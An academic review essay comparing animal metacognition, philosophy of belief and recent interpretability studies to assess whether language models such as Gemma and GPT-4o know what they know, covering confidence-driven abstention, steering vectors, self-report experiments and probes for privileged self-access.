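Monkeys might learn from long training which outward features of a trial predict failure. They could then decline a test after a long delay, for example, without consulting their memory. In *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, Templer and Hampton (2011) therefore made several changes that made remembering harder and one that made it easier. The monkeys declined more often when remembering was harder and less often when it was easier. One outward feature would be hard-pressed to explain all of these results,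 so the monkeys were probably responding to something internal.

### Carruthers and Proust on what the monkeys represent

The philosopher Peter Carruthers can accept that conclusion. In *Meta-cognition in Animals: A Skeptical Look* (2008), he argues that experiments of this kind show only first-order states, which are about the world rather than the animal's own mind. On his account, beliefs and desires come in different strengths, and an animal acts on whichever combination is strongest.

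In Hampton's task, a monkey might remember with some strength p that a certain image came first. It would take the test if

p × value of a peanut > value of a pellet

If a pellet is worth 0.6 of a peanut to the monkey, the monkey will take the test when p is above 0.6 and decline when p is lower, so its choices will follow its memory closely. But p is just the strength of the memory, which can affect the choice without the monkey representing it. Similarly, an animal can drink because it is thirsty without thinking about its thirst.

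Some animals hesitate or look for more information when a choice is hard, which might suggest that they notice their own uncertainty. Carruthers proposes that they have a mechanism that delays action when their motivations for two options are about equally strong. In later work with J. Brendan Ritchie, he treats the feeling of uncertainty as a bad feeling about the option the animal is considering, rather than a thought about the animal's own beliefs.

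The timing of Hampton's task complicates this explanation, because the monkey has to decide before there is any image to touch. But a still-active memory could make the test seem more attractive in advance. Hampton (2019) maintains that some monkey metacognition appears to rest on introspection of private mental states. Generalization tests can show that the monkeys use something private, but the strength of a first-order memory is also private, so such results are compatible with both views.

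The philosopher Joëlle Proust argues in *The Philosophy of Metacognition* (2013) that metacognition does not require thoughts about thoughts, because a feeling can evaluate a mental activity without using concepts such as "memory" or "belief". A feeling of knowing indicates how promising it is to keep trying to remember, and it leads the animal or person to continue or stop. It is metacognitive because it draws on how the mental activity is going and helps to control it. A monkey could have such a feeling without any idea that it has a mind.

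Carruthers and Proust could agree about everything the monkeys do and still disagree about whether to call it metacognition, so their dispute is partly about the word. But their views also differ on what researchers would need to find in a model. Carruthers's view requires a state that represents the model's own memory as such, while Proust's requires a signal that draws on the model's attempt to remember and regulates that attempt.

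The latents in Gemma 2 partly meet the second requirement, because raising or lowering them changes how much the model attends to a name while it retrieves facts. It is less clear whether they draw on how retrieval is going, since nobody seems to have shown that the latents change when the stored facts do. The evidence from monkeys is stronger, because their choices vary with what they remember from one trial to the next.

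Carruthers's position also shows that one can accept much of the comparison between people and models and still deny that the model knows its own mind. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), he argues that people learn about most of their own thoughts by interpreting evidence, much as they learn about other people's. Since he thinks people rely on cues too, his objection to the monkeys is that, unlike people, they may not use the cues to form beliefs about their own minds. A similar objection would apply to Gemma.

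### When the search comes up empty

Another possible difference is that people can correct a mistaken feeling of knowing. Someone who chose "retrieve" for 24 # 36 soon finds that no answer comes. In Koriat's experiment, students who couldn't report a single letter gave an average rating of only 17.9 and recognised the string at about chance level.

Nelson and colleagues found that people with a stronger feeling of knowing searched longer before leaving a question blank. This fits the idea that the feeling controls the search, although a long search could also strengthen the feeling. When people gave a wrong answer instead, the relationship disappeared or reversed.

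Failure corrects the feeling of knowing mainly when people notice they have failed. A person who wrongly comes up with "Liechtenstein" doesn't notice the mistake, and the answer may make her more confident. So human self-correction is less reliable than it first seems, and it works worst on the errors that most resemble hallucinations.

A language model can always write something, even when it fails to retrieve a fact, because it assigns probabilities to possible next tokens at each step. For example, Claude continued a sentence about Michael Batkin, an unknown person, with "pickleball". The familiarity latents are also unlikely to register a failed search, because Gemma 2 computes them at the name, before its later layers have finished retrieving the fact.

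Self-reports are more promising. Their link to how consistently a model answers suggests that they respond to more than the name.

A model that writes out its reasoning can also read the results of its own search. Fu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B work through mathematics problems and asked it at successive points in each solution whether it could solve the problem correctly. As the solution grew, the model's confidence moved towards 1 on problems where it finally said "yes" and towards 0 where it finally said "no". But this compares the model's early judgments with its last one, not with whether the solution was right, so the model may have been correcting its judgment or just settling on one.

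Researchers could use something like Reder and Ritter's switched problems to test whether a model corrects a misleading feeling of familiarity by trying to remember, as people sometimes do. They would ask about people whose names the model recognises but about whom it doesn't know a particular fact. The model would judge whether it could answer, try to answer, and then judge again. Some copies would read an unrelated passage of the same length instead of trying to answer, because Fu and colleagues found that a few irrelevant words can lower a model's confidence. The model would be making this correction if its confidence fell further after a failed attempt than after the passage, and did not fall after a successful attempt.

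## Whether the signal connects with confidence, reports and policies

A failed attempt to remember can correct a model's feeling of familiarity only if that familiarity is connected to the model's confidence. To count as integrated, the familiarity must also be available to other processes, such as the model's self-reports and the policies it is instructed to follow. Most of the evidence about the entity latents in Gemma 2 concerns refusal and factual recall. If the latents affected nothing else, it would be hard to say that the model, and not just a mechanism inside it, knew what information it lacked.

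### States that feed a single process

Our minds contain plenty of information that we can't use freely. English speakers can tell at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, but they often can't say which rule it breaks. If their brains store the rule, it helps produce their belief about the sentence, but they don't believe the rule itself. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, used "subdoxastic" for states like this, which help cause beliefs without being beliefs. Stich also gives an example from vision. If both eyes see the same pattern of random dots, except that one patch is slightly further to the side in one eye's copy, the patch seems to float in front of the rest or behind it. Some part of the visual system must register the shift, but the viewer has no belief about it.

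According to Stich, beliefs differ from these states in access and inferential integration. People have access to their beliefs, so a cooperative adult who believes something will usually say so when asked, but nobody can report the shift of the dots that way. Beliefs are also inferentially integrated, which means that a belief can lead to almost any conclusion when combined with suitable other beliefs. For example, a linguist who believes a certain rule of grammar, and also believes that Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken if the rule holds, will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. An ordinary speaker whose brain merely stores the rule can share the second belief and never reach that conclusion.

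This is why isolation counts against ownership. When we say that a person knows something, and not just that part of her brain registers it, we expect her to be able to use it in whatever she is doing. The stored rule helps her understand and judge sentences, but she can't apply it to anything else. A familiarity signal that could only trigger an apology would be isolated in much the same way.

The philosopher Gilbert Harman used the word "belief" more broadly. He argued that we use the stimulation of our retinas to infer how far away things are, and since we make inferences from beliefs, those stimulations are beliefs too. Stich accepts that perception may involve inference but denies that only beliefs can take part in it. If accessible, well-connected states differ from isolated ones, then calling both kinds beliefs means we need a new word for the accessible kind. Similarly, we can call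 the entity latents self-knowledge without knowing what else in the model they can influence.

A state can also be accessible without being integrated. A post on the Brains blog, also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes a hypothetical person who can consciously judge that a principle of grammar holds but still doesn't draw the conclusion about Chomsky. A model might likewise have a signal that changes only its answer to "Do you know this person?", so a self-report alone can't establish integration.

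### A thermometer in the head

Integration may not be enough for knowledge either. *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* discusses a story from Keith Lehrer's 1990 book *Theory of Knowledge*, in which a surgeon implants a device in Mr Truetemp's head. The device measures the temperature and gives him accurate thoughts about it. He doesn't know the device is there, and he accepts the thoughts without ever checking a thermometer. Lehrer says that when Mr Truetemp correctly thinks it is 104 degrees, he still doesn't know that it is, because he has no idea whether his thoughts about the temperature are reliable.

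Truetemp's thoughts would pass Stich's tests. He can report them, and he can use the thought that it is 104 degrees to conclude that he should stay indoors. But he has no perspective on where the thoughts come from or whether to trust them.

Process reliabilists, who hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, can reply that Truetemp does know the temperature, however odd that sounds. Beebe (2004), in *Reliabilism, Truetemp and New Perceptual Faculties*, argues that the story leaves out too much. He takes studies of real people who received new perceptual faculties to suggest that Truetemp's brain and thinking must have adjusted a great deal to the device, which makes the case less damaging to reliabilism. *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* agrees with Lehrer that Truetemp lacks knowledge. It points out that he never learned to detect the temperature through practice,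 as an archer learns to shoot, and that he isn't curious about why he keeps having these thoughts.

*Lecture Notes, Lehrer's Theory of Knowledge, Chapter 7* describes a compromise based on the philosopher Ernest Sosa's distinction between animal and reflective knowledge. Animal knowledge requires only the right kind of connection to the truth, so Truetemp could have it. Reflective knowledge also requires a perspective on that connection.

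If a familiarity signal tracks what a model has stored, a reliabilist could credit the model with animal knowledge of its own memory. Reflective knowledge would require more; for example, the model might have to give the signal less weight after learning that the signal often fails on recent songs.

### Asking Gemma whether it knows a name

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the entity latents affect a self-report. They asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew a certain player, movie, city or song, and told it to answer yes or no. They then measured how strongly it favored "yes":

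L = ln(P(yes) / P(no))

Raising the unknown-entity latent on a known name lowered L, and raising the known-entity latent on an unknown name increased it. So the latents influence a self-report as well as refusals, which is some evidence of integration.

Ferrando and colleagues describe the effect as slight, and a small change in L can leave the reply unchanged. If L falls from 3 to 2, for instance, "yes" is still about seven times as likely as "no". The effect is also hard to compare with the one on refusals, because the researchers steered only at the name in the yes-or-no test but also steered the tokens after it in the refusal experiment. Che and Li later found that most of the refusal effect depended on those later tokens.

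Even without steering, Gemma favored "yes" for names it didn't know, which is a bigger problem for integration. It also declines some questions about unknown names, so its refusals and its self-reports don't seem to draw on what it knows in the same way. We would be puzzled by a person who said she had no information about a player and then said she was sure she knew him.

### Confidence and the choice to abstain

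Kumaran, Daw and colleagues ran a much broader test in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026). They studied a model's confidence in a particular answer, rather than its familiarity with a name, and asked whether it affects what the model does. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, and three open models: Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B.

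The researchers turned a set of difficult factual questions, SimpleQA, into multiple-choice questions with four options. One asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The correct option was Michael Sugeno, and the wrong ones ranged from a plausible name, Kazuo Tanaka, to "Golden Gate". The experiment had four phases:

1. Each model answered 1,000 questions and could not abstain. The researchers recorded its confidence in each answer.
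2. The models saw the same questions with a fifth option, which was to abstain.
3. The researchers steered Gemma on 500 of the questions while it could abstain.
4. They told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%.

They measured confidence in the first phase in two ways. Calibrated confidence starts from the probability that the model assigns to its chosen option. Language models are often overconfident, so the researchers divided the model's raw scores z by a constant τ before converting them into probabilities:

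calibrated probabilities = softmax(z / τ)

A larger τ makes the probabilities less extreme but keeps the options in the same order. The researchers chose τ for each model so that its confidence matched its accuracy on a separate set of 1,000 questions. To measure verbal confidence, they showed the model the question and its own answer and asked it to choose one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

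In the second phase, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, a modest improvement on the 63.7% it scored when it had to answer everything. GPT-4o had originally got about 36% of the questions wrong, so by abstaining on 57% it could in principle have avoided every error.

Kumaran and colleagues then modeled the probability that a model would abstain on a question, using its confidence from the first phase:

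P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β_C × confidence + β_D × difficulty)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. Difficulty is the share of 20 GPT-4o runs that got the question right, with the options in a different order each time. The coefficients β measure how strongly each factor matters. For GPT-4o, β_C was about −4.9, so a rise of 10 percentage points in confidence lowered the probability of abstention by about 12 percentage points.

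When the expression in the brackets is zero, the model is equally likely to answer or abstain. The confidence at that point is its implicit threshold:

| Model | Accuracy without abstaining | Abstention when allowed | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 38% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 68% |

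GPT-4o's exact threshold is uncertain. In the version of the statistical model that uses only confidence, the published coefficients are β₀ = 2.746 and β_C = −4.871, which put the threshold at 2.746 / 4.871, or about 56%.

Confidence predicted GPT-4o's abstention far better than the other predictors tested, which included the question's difficulty, its subject matter and wording, and how easily a Wikipedia search turned up relevant text. In the full model, the effect of confidence was about ten times as large as any of theirs. Yet the full model had a pseudo-R² of only 0.139, where 0 means no improvement over always predicting the average abstention rate and 1 means perfect prediction. These predictors therefore leave out much of what determines whether GPT-4o abstains on a particular question.

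The prompt told the models that some questions might have no correct answer among the options, and to abstain if no answer was clearly correct. Every question actually had a correct option. A model that abstained may therefore have been judging the options without assessing its own memory.

Kumaran and colleagues found that confidence predicts abstention in every model they analyzed. They also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained only 4% of the time, so the finding covers only models that abstain reasonably often.

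### Following an instructed threshold

In the fourth phase, the prompt told each model to silently rate its chance of being right and to answer only if the rating was above T%. Following this instruction comes closer to Stich's idea of integration than a simple refusal does, because a state that produced only one fixed response couldn't be used to follow a policy the model had just read.

All four models abstained more as the threshold T rose, and abstained less on questions where their confidence in the first phase had been high. For GPT-4o, adding confidence to a statistical model that used only the threshold raised the pseudo-R² from 0.11 to 0.24. The first phase had no threshold and no option to abstain, so the later instruction couldn't have influenced the confidence scores.

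The models didn't follow the policy exactly, however. Kumaran and colleagues calculated how many points of threshold one point of confidence offsets, which should be 1 if a model simply compares the two. It was 1.80 for GPT-4o, 1.49 for Qwen, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma. GPT-4o was also very cautious overall. Ignoring a small adjustment for difficulty, the threshold at which it abstained half the time was

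T = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

With 80% confidence, this gives a threshold of about 46%. GPT-4o should have answered at any threshold below 80%.

These results show that both confidence and the instruction affect abstention, but they don't show that the models compare one with the other. The statistical model adds the two effects together, so it would fit equally well if a higher number in the prompt made the models more cautious in general and confidence separately made them more willing to answer. The wide range of offsets fits that explanation at least as well as it fits a comparison.

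The policy's effect also depends on its wording. With the prompt used for the other models, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time at thresholds below 80%, and the threshold had no significant effect. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. Choosing a prompt this way doesn't necessarily create a link between abstention and confidence, but the need to do so shows that Gemma can't apply its confidence to the policy under every wording.

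### Steering confidence in Gemma

So far, the evidence shows that confidence predicts abstention. To test whether it causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B. They began with questions that Gemma had answered correctly in the second phase, when it could have abstained, and calculated a margin for each:

m = highest probability among the four answers − probability of abstaining

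The researchers computed a confidence vector by averaging Gemma's hidden states at the last token of the prompt for 25 questions with large margins and 25 with small ones, then subtracting one average from the other. They added or subtracted this vector at one layer at a time while Gemma answered 500 other questions. At its strongest, the added vector was about 6% as long as the hidden state, far smaller than in the original steering of Gemma 2.

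Without steering, the abstention rate was about 28%. Averaged across layers 30 to 40, the strongest push towards low confidence raised it to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

The vector may contain more than confidence, though. Gemma's average confidence in its answer was 0.64 in the large-margin group and 0.29 in the small-margin group, but its average probability of abstaining also differed, at 0.12 and 0.27. Adding the vector could therefore have made Gemma less likely to abstain without making it more confident in any answer.

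Kumaran and colleagues used a mediation analysis to find out how the steering worked. This kind of analysis divides an effect into the parts that pass through different intermediate changes. Their main mediator was the change in the same margin:

M = m with steering − m without steering

They estimated that M accounted for 67.1% of steering's effect on abstention. Another 26.2% came from changes in the policy, meaning how likely Gemma was to abstain at a given level of confidence. They concluded that steering works mainly by moving confidence from abstention to the answers.

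Much of this result follows from the definitions. Gemma always gave the option with the highest probability, so it abstained when m was below zero. Without steering, the average probability was 0.37 for the best answer and 0.25 for abstaining, a margin of 0.12. On a question with that margin, Gemma will abstain under steering if M is below −0.12 and answer if M is above it. The original margin and M together determine Gemma's choice, so it's no surprise that M explains the choice well. The analysis doesn't include the original margin, which is probably part of the reason M doesn't explain the whole effect.

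The same problem affects another result. Gemma's confidence in its best answer fell when its probability of abstaining rose, with a correlation of −0.89. But the five probabilities add up to 1, so when one rises, the sum of the others must fall.

Kumaran and colleagues recognised a similar difficulty in the fourth phase. Once a model had the threshold and the option to abstain, its confidence in the answers already reflected its decision to abstain, so they used confidence scores from the first phase instead. The mediation analysis does not avoid this problem, because it uses probabilities that Gemma produced while it could abstain.

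The experiment shows that something in Gemma's hidden state before it answers strongly controls abstention. The arithmetic didn't guarantee that a small vector based on 50 questions would change hundreds of decisions about other questions. To show that the signal is confidence, researchers could build the vector from the first phase, when Gemma had no option to abstain, and test whether it still changes abstention in the second phase. They could also test whether the same vector changes Gemma's verbal confidence. If it did, that would be direct evidence of integration. The published steering experiment measured only the choice among the five options and their probabilities.

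When steered to the low-confidence extreme, Gemma answered about a third of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. At the high-confidence extreme, it answered 93% and got 53.7% of those right. If the steering affected only whether Gemma answered, and not which answer it gave, it was right on about 51% of the questions it answered only at the high-confidence extreme. Those questions were therefore only slightly harder for it than the ones it answered at the low-confidence extreme.

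### First-order and second-order confidence

Psychologists distinguish two ways confidence could arise. First-order confidence comes from the same evidence that selects the answer, so a person is confident when that evidence clearly favors one option. Second-order confidence comes from a further evaluation of the answer, which can draw on other information. For example, a typist may sense that she has hit the wrong key as soon as she presses it. Second-order confidence is an evaluation of an answer and need not involve knowing what one has stored, though the name may suggest otherwise.

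Kumaran and colleagues treat calibrated confidence as a rough measure of first-order confidence, because it comes from the probabilities that determine the answer. Verbal confidence is closer to second-order confidence, because the model gives it in a separate run, after reading its own answer. The two measures were only moderately correlated (0.32 to 0.43).

If abstention depended only on first-order confidence, verbal confidence should add little to the prediction. It improved the prediction for all four models:

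| Model | AUROC for correctness, calibrated | AUROC for correctness, verbal | Pseudo-R² for abstention, calibrated only | Pseudo-R² for abstention, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.746 | 0.546 | 0.153 | 0.215 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.631 | 0.533 | 0.143 | 0.207 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.681 | 0.559 | 0.191 | 0.233 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.703 | 0.604 | 0.121 | 0.155 |

The pseudo-R² figures are for the second phase, with controls for difficulty and content. In the fourth phase, verbal confidence again improved the fit, though for DeepSeek it raised the pseudo-R² by only 0.002.

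This is the study's best evidence that abstention and self-reports share something beyond the strength of the leading answer. But what they share has little to do with correctness. Gemma's verbal confidence predicted when it would abstain, yet separated its correct answers from its wrong ones barely better than chance. Abstention and verbal confidence could both reflect a general caution about certain kinds of question. Kumaran and colleagues say the results are consistent with second-order confidence but don't uniquely establish it. The results are also correlational, since the researchers never changed verbal confidence to see whether abstention changed too.

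### What Gemma's hidden state predicts

If both measures of confidence are partial readings of one internal state, the hidden state should contain the information in each. Kumaran and colleagues trained probes on Gemma's hidden state in the first phase, just before it answered. The probes explained up to 58% of the variance in calibrated confidence and 39% of the variance in verbal confidence. When the researchers predicted one measure from the hidden state, adding the other measure as a predictor improved the prediction by almost nothing.

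They then trained a probe to predict whether Gemma's answer would be correct. It did poorly, with an AUROC of 0.59 at best, slightly below that of calibrated confidence. They also tested whether the part of the probe's score that the two confidence measures didn't explain predicted abstention in the second phase. Its AUROC was 0.51, about chance. If Gemma had some hidden way of telling that an answer was wrong, and used it when deciding to abstain, that remainder should have predicted abstention. Kumaran and colleagues therefore concluded that confidence signals drive Gemma's decision to abstain, and that the decision does not draw on privileged access to whether the answer is correct. They still suggest that language models have some ability to detect errors using information beyond their output probabilities.

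The conclusion about abstention is reasonable, but the test is weak because the probe finds hardly any information about correctness. That leaves hardly any remainder to test, so we would expect a result at chance even if Gemma used information that the probe missed.

Correctness is also a poor substitute for knowledge in a multiple-choice test. Suppose Gemma knew the answer to 10% of the questions. On the rest, it ruled out the two least plausible options and guessed between the other two. It would be right 10% + 45% = 55% of the time, which is its actual accuracy. Suppose it also had a signal that perfectly marked the 10% it knew. About 18% of its correct answers would carry the mark and the rest would be lucky guesses, so the signal's AUROC for correctness would be 0.18 + 0.82 × 0.5 = 0.59, the same as the probe's. The study doesn't show that Gemma has such a signal, but an AUROC of 0.59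 can't rule it out.

The hidden state also predicted whether Gemma would abstain, in ways that the researchers couldn't explain. Its AUROC was still 0.77 after they controlled for both measures of confidence, and fell only to 0.75 when they controlled for difficulty, content and the ease of finding relevant text. Gemma produced these hidden states before it saw the option to abstain, so they couldn't simply reflect a decision to choose it.

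Familiarity with the names could be part of what is missing, but there is little evidence for it. At the last token of the question, before Gemma had read the options, probes could not predict either measure of confidence. The hidden state at that token weakly predicted abstention, with an AUROC of 0.62 after controlling for confidence. If familiarity is responsible, it affects Gemma's abstention in this test without much affecting its confidence, which would be evidence against integration. Nobody seems to have measured the entity latents in the same experiment, so we don't know whether they contribute.

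### Changing the hidden state but not the text

Kumaran and colleagues collected self-reports but didn't try to change them by intervening inside the model. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) tried this with Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*. They use "belief" to mean any representation of a possible answer that forms while a model processes a question. For example, if a prompt states that the capital of France is New York and then asks for the capital, the model may represent both Paris and New York.

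To measure how dominant each belief was, the researchers replaced the x in a new prompt, "Sure, I'll tell you about x", with hidden states copied from the model's reasoning. They then checked how often the model mentioned Paris or New York.

These beliefs respond to more than the words of the answer. The false answer became more dominant when a prompt attributed the false claim to *Encyclopedia Britannica* than when it attributed the claim to an anonymous Reddit post. The models responded much less to information about themselves. When a prompt warned that the model's memory was unreliable and its first answer was probably wrong, the true answer's lead in dominance fell only from 0.45 to 0.42 in Gemma and from 0.61 to 0.56 in Llama. A person who accepted such a warning would lose much more confidence.

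To test self-reports, the researchers showed each model 30 questions. Each question was labeled 1, 2 or 3, according to whether a given belief had been weak, moderate or strong when the model answered it. The prompt described the label only as a score for the activation of the model's "brain". The model then had to label new questions. Gemma labeled 42% to 48% of factual questions correctly and Llama 46% to 54%, compared with 33% for guessing.

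A model could do this by learning which kinds of wording go with which label. The researchers therefore kept the text the same and added a hidden state representing the false answer to the tokens after its mention. The reports changed in the expected direction:

| Report on factual questions | Gemma before | Gemma after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answer strong | 17% | 47% | 7% | 24% |
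| True answer weak | 48% | 58% | 23% | 73% |

The results were weaker on puzzles about which person or thing a pronoun refers to. Gemma reported a strong belief in the wrong answer more often, but its reports about the right answer didn't change consistently. Llama's reports didn't change at all, possibly because its beliefs about these puzzles were already hard to tell apart.

The same kind of intervention also affected the models' answers. When the researchers added a hidden state representing the answer a model hadn't chosen, the model's preference moved towards that answer in 67% to 85% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. So a representation of a possible answer can influence both what a model says about the world and what it reports about itself, which is a clearer case of integration than the entity latents provide. But this representation concerns which answer the model favors,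 not whether the model knows the answer.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that models monitor their beliefs. The result rules out reports that depend on the text alone, but the report would change in the same way if a model were only judging how much the question emphasises New York. A model's understanding of the text is made up of hidden states, and the intervention changed those, so adding a representation of New York would make that emphasis seem stronger.

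## What the model has that an outside probe lacks

A signal can influence a model's refusals and self-reports even if an outsider could get the same information just as easily. So if self-knowledge requires privileged access, a way of finding out about one's own state that others lack, this influence isn't enough to show that the model has it. Whether a model has privileged access depends on which outsiders it is compared with and what they are allowed to examine.

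### Three outside observers

| Observer | What the observer can use |
|---|---|
| Reader | The text that goes into the model and the text that comes out |
| Peer model | The same question, plus whatever the peer itself has learned |
| Inside probe | The model's own hidden states |

Experiments can settle whether a model has an advantage over a reader or a peer model. A reader can't see the model's hidden states, and a peer has stored different facts, so either might miss something unless the question alone makes clear how hard it is.

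An inside probe can in principle read anything that the model's report could reveal. Suppose we ask a model many questions of the form "Can you answer this?" Let K be whether it has the answer stored, h the hidden state at the last layer just before it replies, and r its one-word reply. The model computes the probabilities of "yes" and "no" from h, so K can affect r only through h:

K → h → r, and therefore I(r; K) ≤ I(h; K)

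I again stands for mutual information. This is the data processing inequality, and it means that the reply can't reveal more about K than the hidden state h does. An observer who copied the model's final step would match the model's own report, and one who decoded h better might do better than the report.

A real probe can still miss a lot, because it may be too simple or have too few training examples. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) warns against concluding that a model lacks a feature because a probe failed to find it. But access to a model's internals doesn't always help in practice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a study in which AI agents tried to predict how a model would behave under changed conditions. The agents did no better with tools for reading the model's activations than with the transcript alone.

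### Reading the temperature from the text

The dispute over whether models can report their sampling temperature shows how easily evidence available to any reader can be mistaken for introspection. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words. The software divides the model's raw scores for the next token by the temperature before picking one, so a high temperature makes unlikely words more common.

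In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan asked Google's Gemini to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge whether the model's temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, Gemini wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "LOW". At a high temperature, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding across flood plains and answered "HIGH". Comsa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection, because they require only that a report accurately describe an internal state and that the state help cause the report. Here the temperature helped cause the report by shaping the sentence that led to it.

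*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, by Siyuan Song and colleagues, objects that this definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a feverish person's temperature while she sleeps and shows her the thermometer when she wakes up. If she then says she has a fever, her report is accurate and her temperature helped cause it, but she learned of the fever from the thermometer, as anyone else could have.

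Song and colleagues also tested models' reports of their own temperature. They had two GPT-4 models and two Gemini models write factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, each model judged the temperature used for its own sentences and for those of the other models. Its reports about itself were no more accurate than another model's guesses, and neither was more accurate than chance.

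The second result is also a problem for the looser definition, which requires accuracy. If the reports are no better than chance overall, a few correct ones could easily be luck. Comsa and Shanahan say their examples were meant to clarify the concept, not to measure accuracy.

The dispute has limited bearing on familiarity signals. The software applies the temperature after the model has computed its scores, so the model can detect the temperature only from the words it has already written. A familiarity signal, however, is part of the hidden state before the model writes anything. The model could therefore have an advantage over a reader in judging its own knowledge, even if it has none in judging its temperature.

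Models are also poor at describing themselves more generally. According to *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a model's self-descriptions are stable when researchers repeat the questions, but they fit other models about as well as they fit the model itself.

### A quantity that a reader can't recover

Aoki and colleagues designed an experiment in which reading the text wouldn't help. Under their strict definition, a model has privileged access to a quantity if a reader of its inputs and outputs can't reliably recover the quantity, but the model can because its internal states encode it.

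One study adapted neurofeedback, a technique in which people learn to change their own brain activity by watching a score computed from it. A model had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns, and after each turn it received a score that a probe computed from its hidden states. In one condition, for example, the score rose when the hidden states looked more positive in sentiment, and in another it rose when they looked more negative. The model was instructed only to make the score as high as possible, and the conversation never revealed what the score measured.

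The researchers ran 120 tests on four models from the Llama and Qwen families, covering sentiment, moral acceptability and truth. In 45 of them, the model's internal activity or its judgment of the sentence differed significantly in the right direction between the two conditions. The differences were small, and more than half of the significant ones came from the sentiment data. In the middle layer, the sentiment readings rose over the session even when the scores were random.

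Aoki and colleagues note that failing their test doesn't rule out the ability. The test requires control as well as access, and a person can know she is hungry without being able to make herself less hungry.

The quantity in this experiment was hidden only from readers, since the researchers produced the score by measuring it with a probe at every turn. So a model could meet the strict definition even for a quantity that a probe of its internals can measure accurately.

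### Peer models and the facts they don't share

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) made a stricter comparison, in which the observer can use another model. It tested whether a model's hidden states contain information about its own success that the other model's hidden states lack. The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, with three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems.

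They recorded the hidden state at the end of each question, before the model answered. They then trained a probe on Gemma's hidden states, for instance, to predict whether Gemma would answer correctly, and another on Llama's hidden states to predict the same thing. They call these a self-probe and an external probe. The gap between them is

gap = AUROC of the self-probe − AUROC of the best external probe

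Across all the questions, the self-probes had little or no advantage over the external probes. Gemma's did a bit better on factual questions, but Gemma's hidden states were usually also the best outside predictor of the other models' success, so they probably just represent questions in more useful detail.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding a real difference. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. Suppose that models A and B answer 100 questions. Both are right on 45, both are wrong on 35, only A is right on 10, and only B is right on 10. An observer who knows only which questions B gets right can predict that A will get the same ones right and the rest wrong. That prediction is correct for 80 questions and has an AUROC of 0.80, although it uses no information about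 A. A self-probe with the same AUROC would look no better, even if it relied entirely on A's own memory.

The researchers therefore kept the probes they had trained on all the questions and tested them only where two models disagreed. If they had trained the probes on the disagreements alone, an external probe could have succeeded by predicting the opposite of its own model's result. A gap now appeared for factual questions in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but not for mathematics. The figures below come from a second analysis, which added a larger model, Qwen3-32B:

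| Model whose success the probes predict | Gap, all TriviaQA questions | Gap, TriviaQA disagreements | Gap, mathematics disagreements (MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.009 |

Ashuach and colleagues describe the factual gap as about 5%. This appears to be the share of the possible improvement that the self-probe achieves, or gap / (1 − AUROC of the best external probe). For Gemma on TriviaQA, the best external probe had an AUROC of about 0.50, so the gap of 0.034 was about 7% of the possible improvement. Gemma's self-probe therefore had an AUROC of only about 0.53, barely better than guessing. These figures are averages over layers, and the gap was larger at the best layers, reaching 0.081 for Gemma. Even so, the private information is slight,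 like the weak signs of correctness in the abstention study.

The test on disagreements also puts the external probe at a disadvantage. In the example with 100 questions, the observer who relied on B was wrong about A on all 20 disagreements. A real external probe will be misled in the same way if it picks up information about B from B's hidden states. Part of the gap may come from that information rather than from anything extra in A. It would still be information that one model has and another lacks, but the gap can make any single model seem to have more of it than it does.

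The difference between facts and mathematics makes sense if the private information comes from memory. Which facts a model has stored depends partly on its own training, while a hard equation is usually hard for every model. The gap was close to zero in the early layers and grew between about a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the network, which fits a model retrieving facts gradually. However, the probes read the hidden state before the model began to solve a problem. A model can make a mistake at any point in a long solution, so private information about its mathematics might appear only later.

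The probes are probably detecting familiarity, at least partly. When the researchers replaced each factual question with a sentence that listed only its names and nouns, the probes kept between 54% and 75% of their advantage over guessing. But this test used all the questions, so it doesn't show whether familiarity explains the part of the signal that is private to the model.
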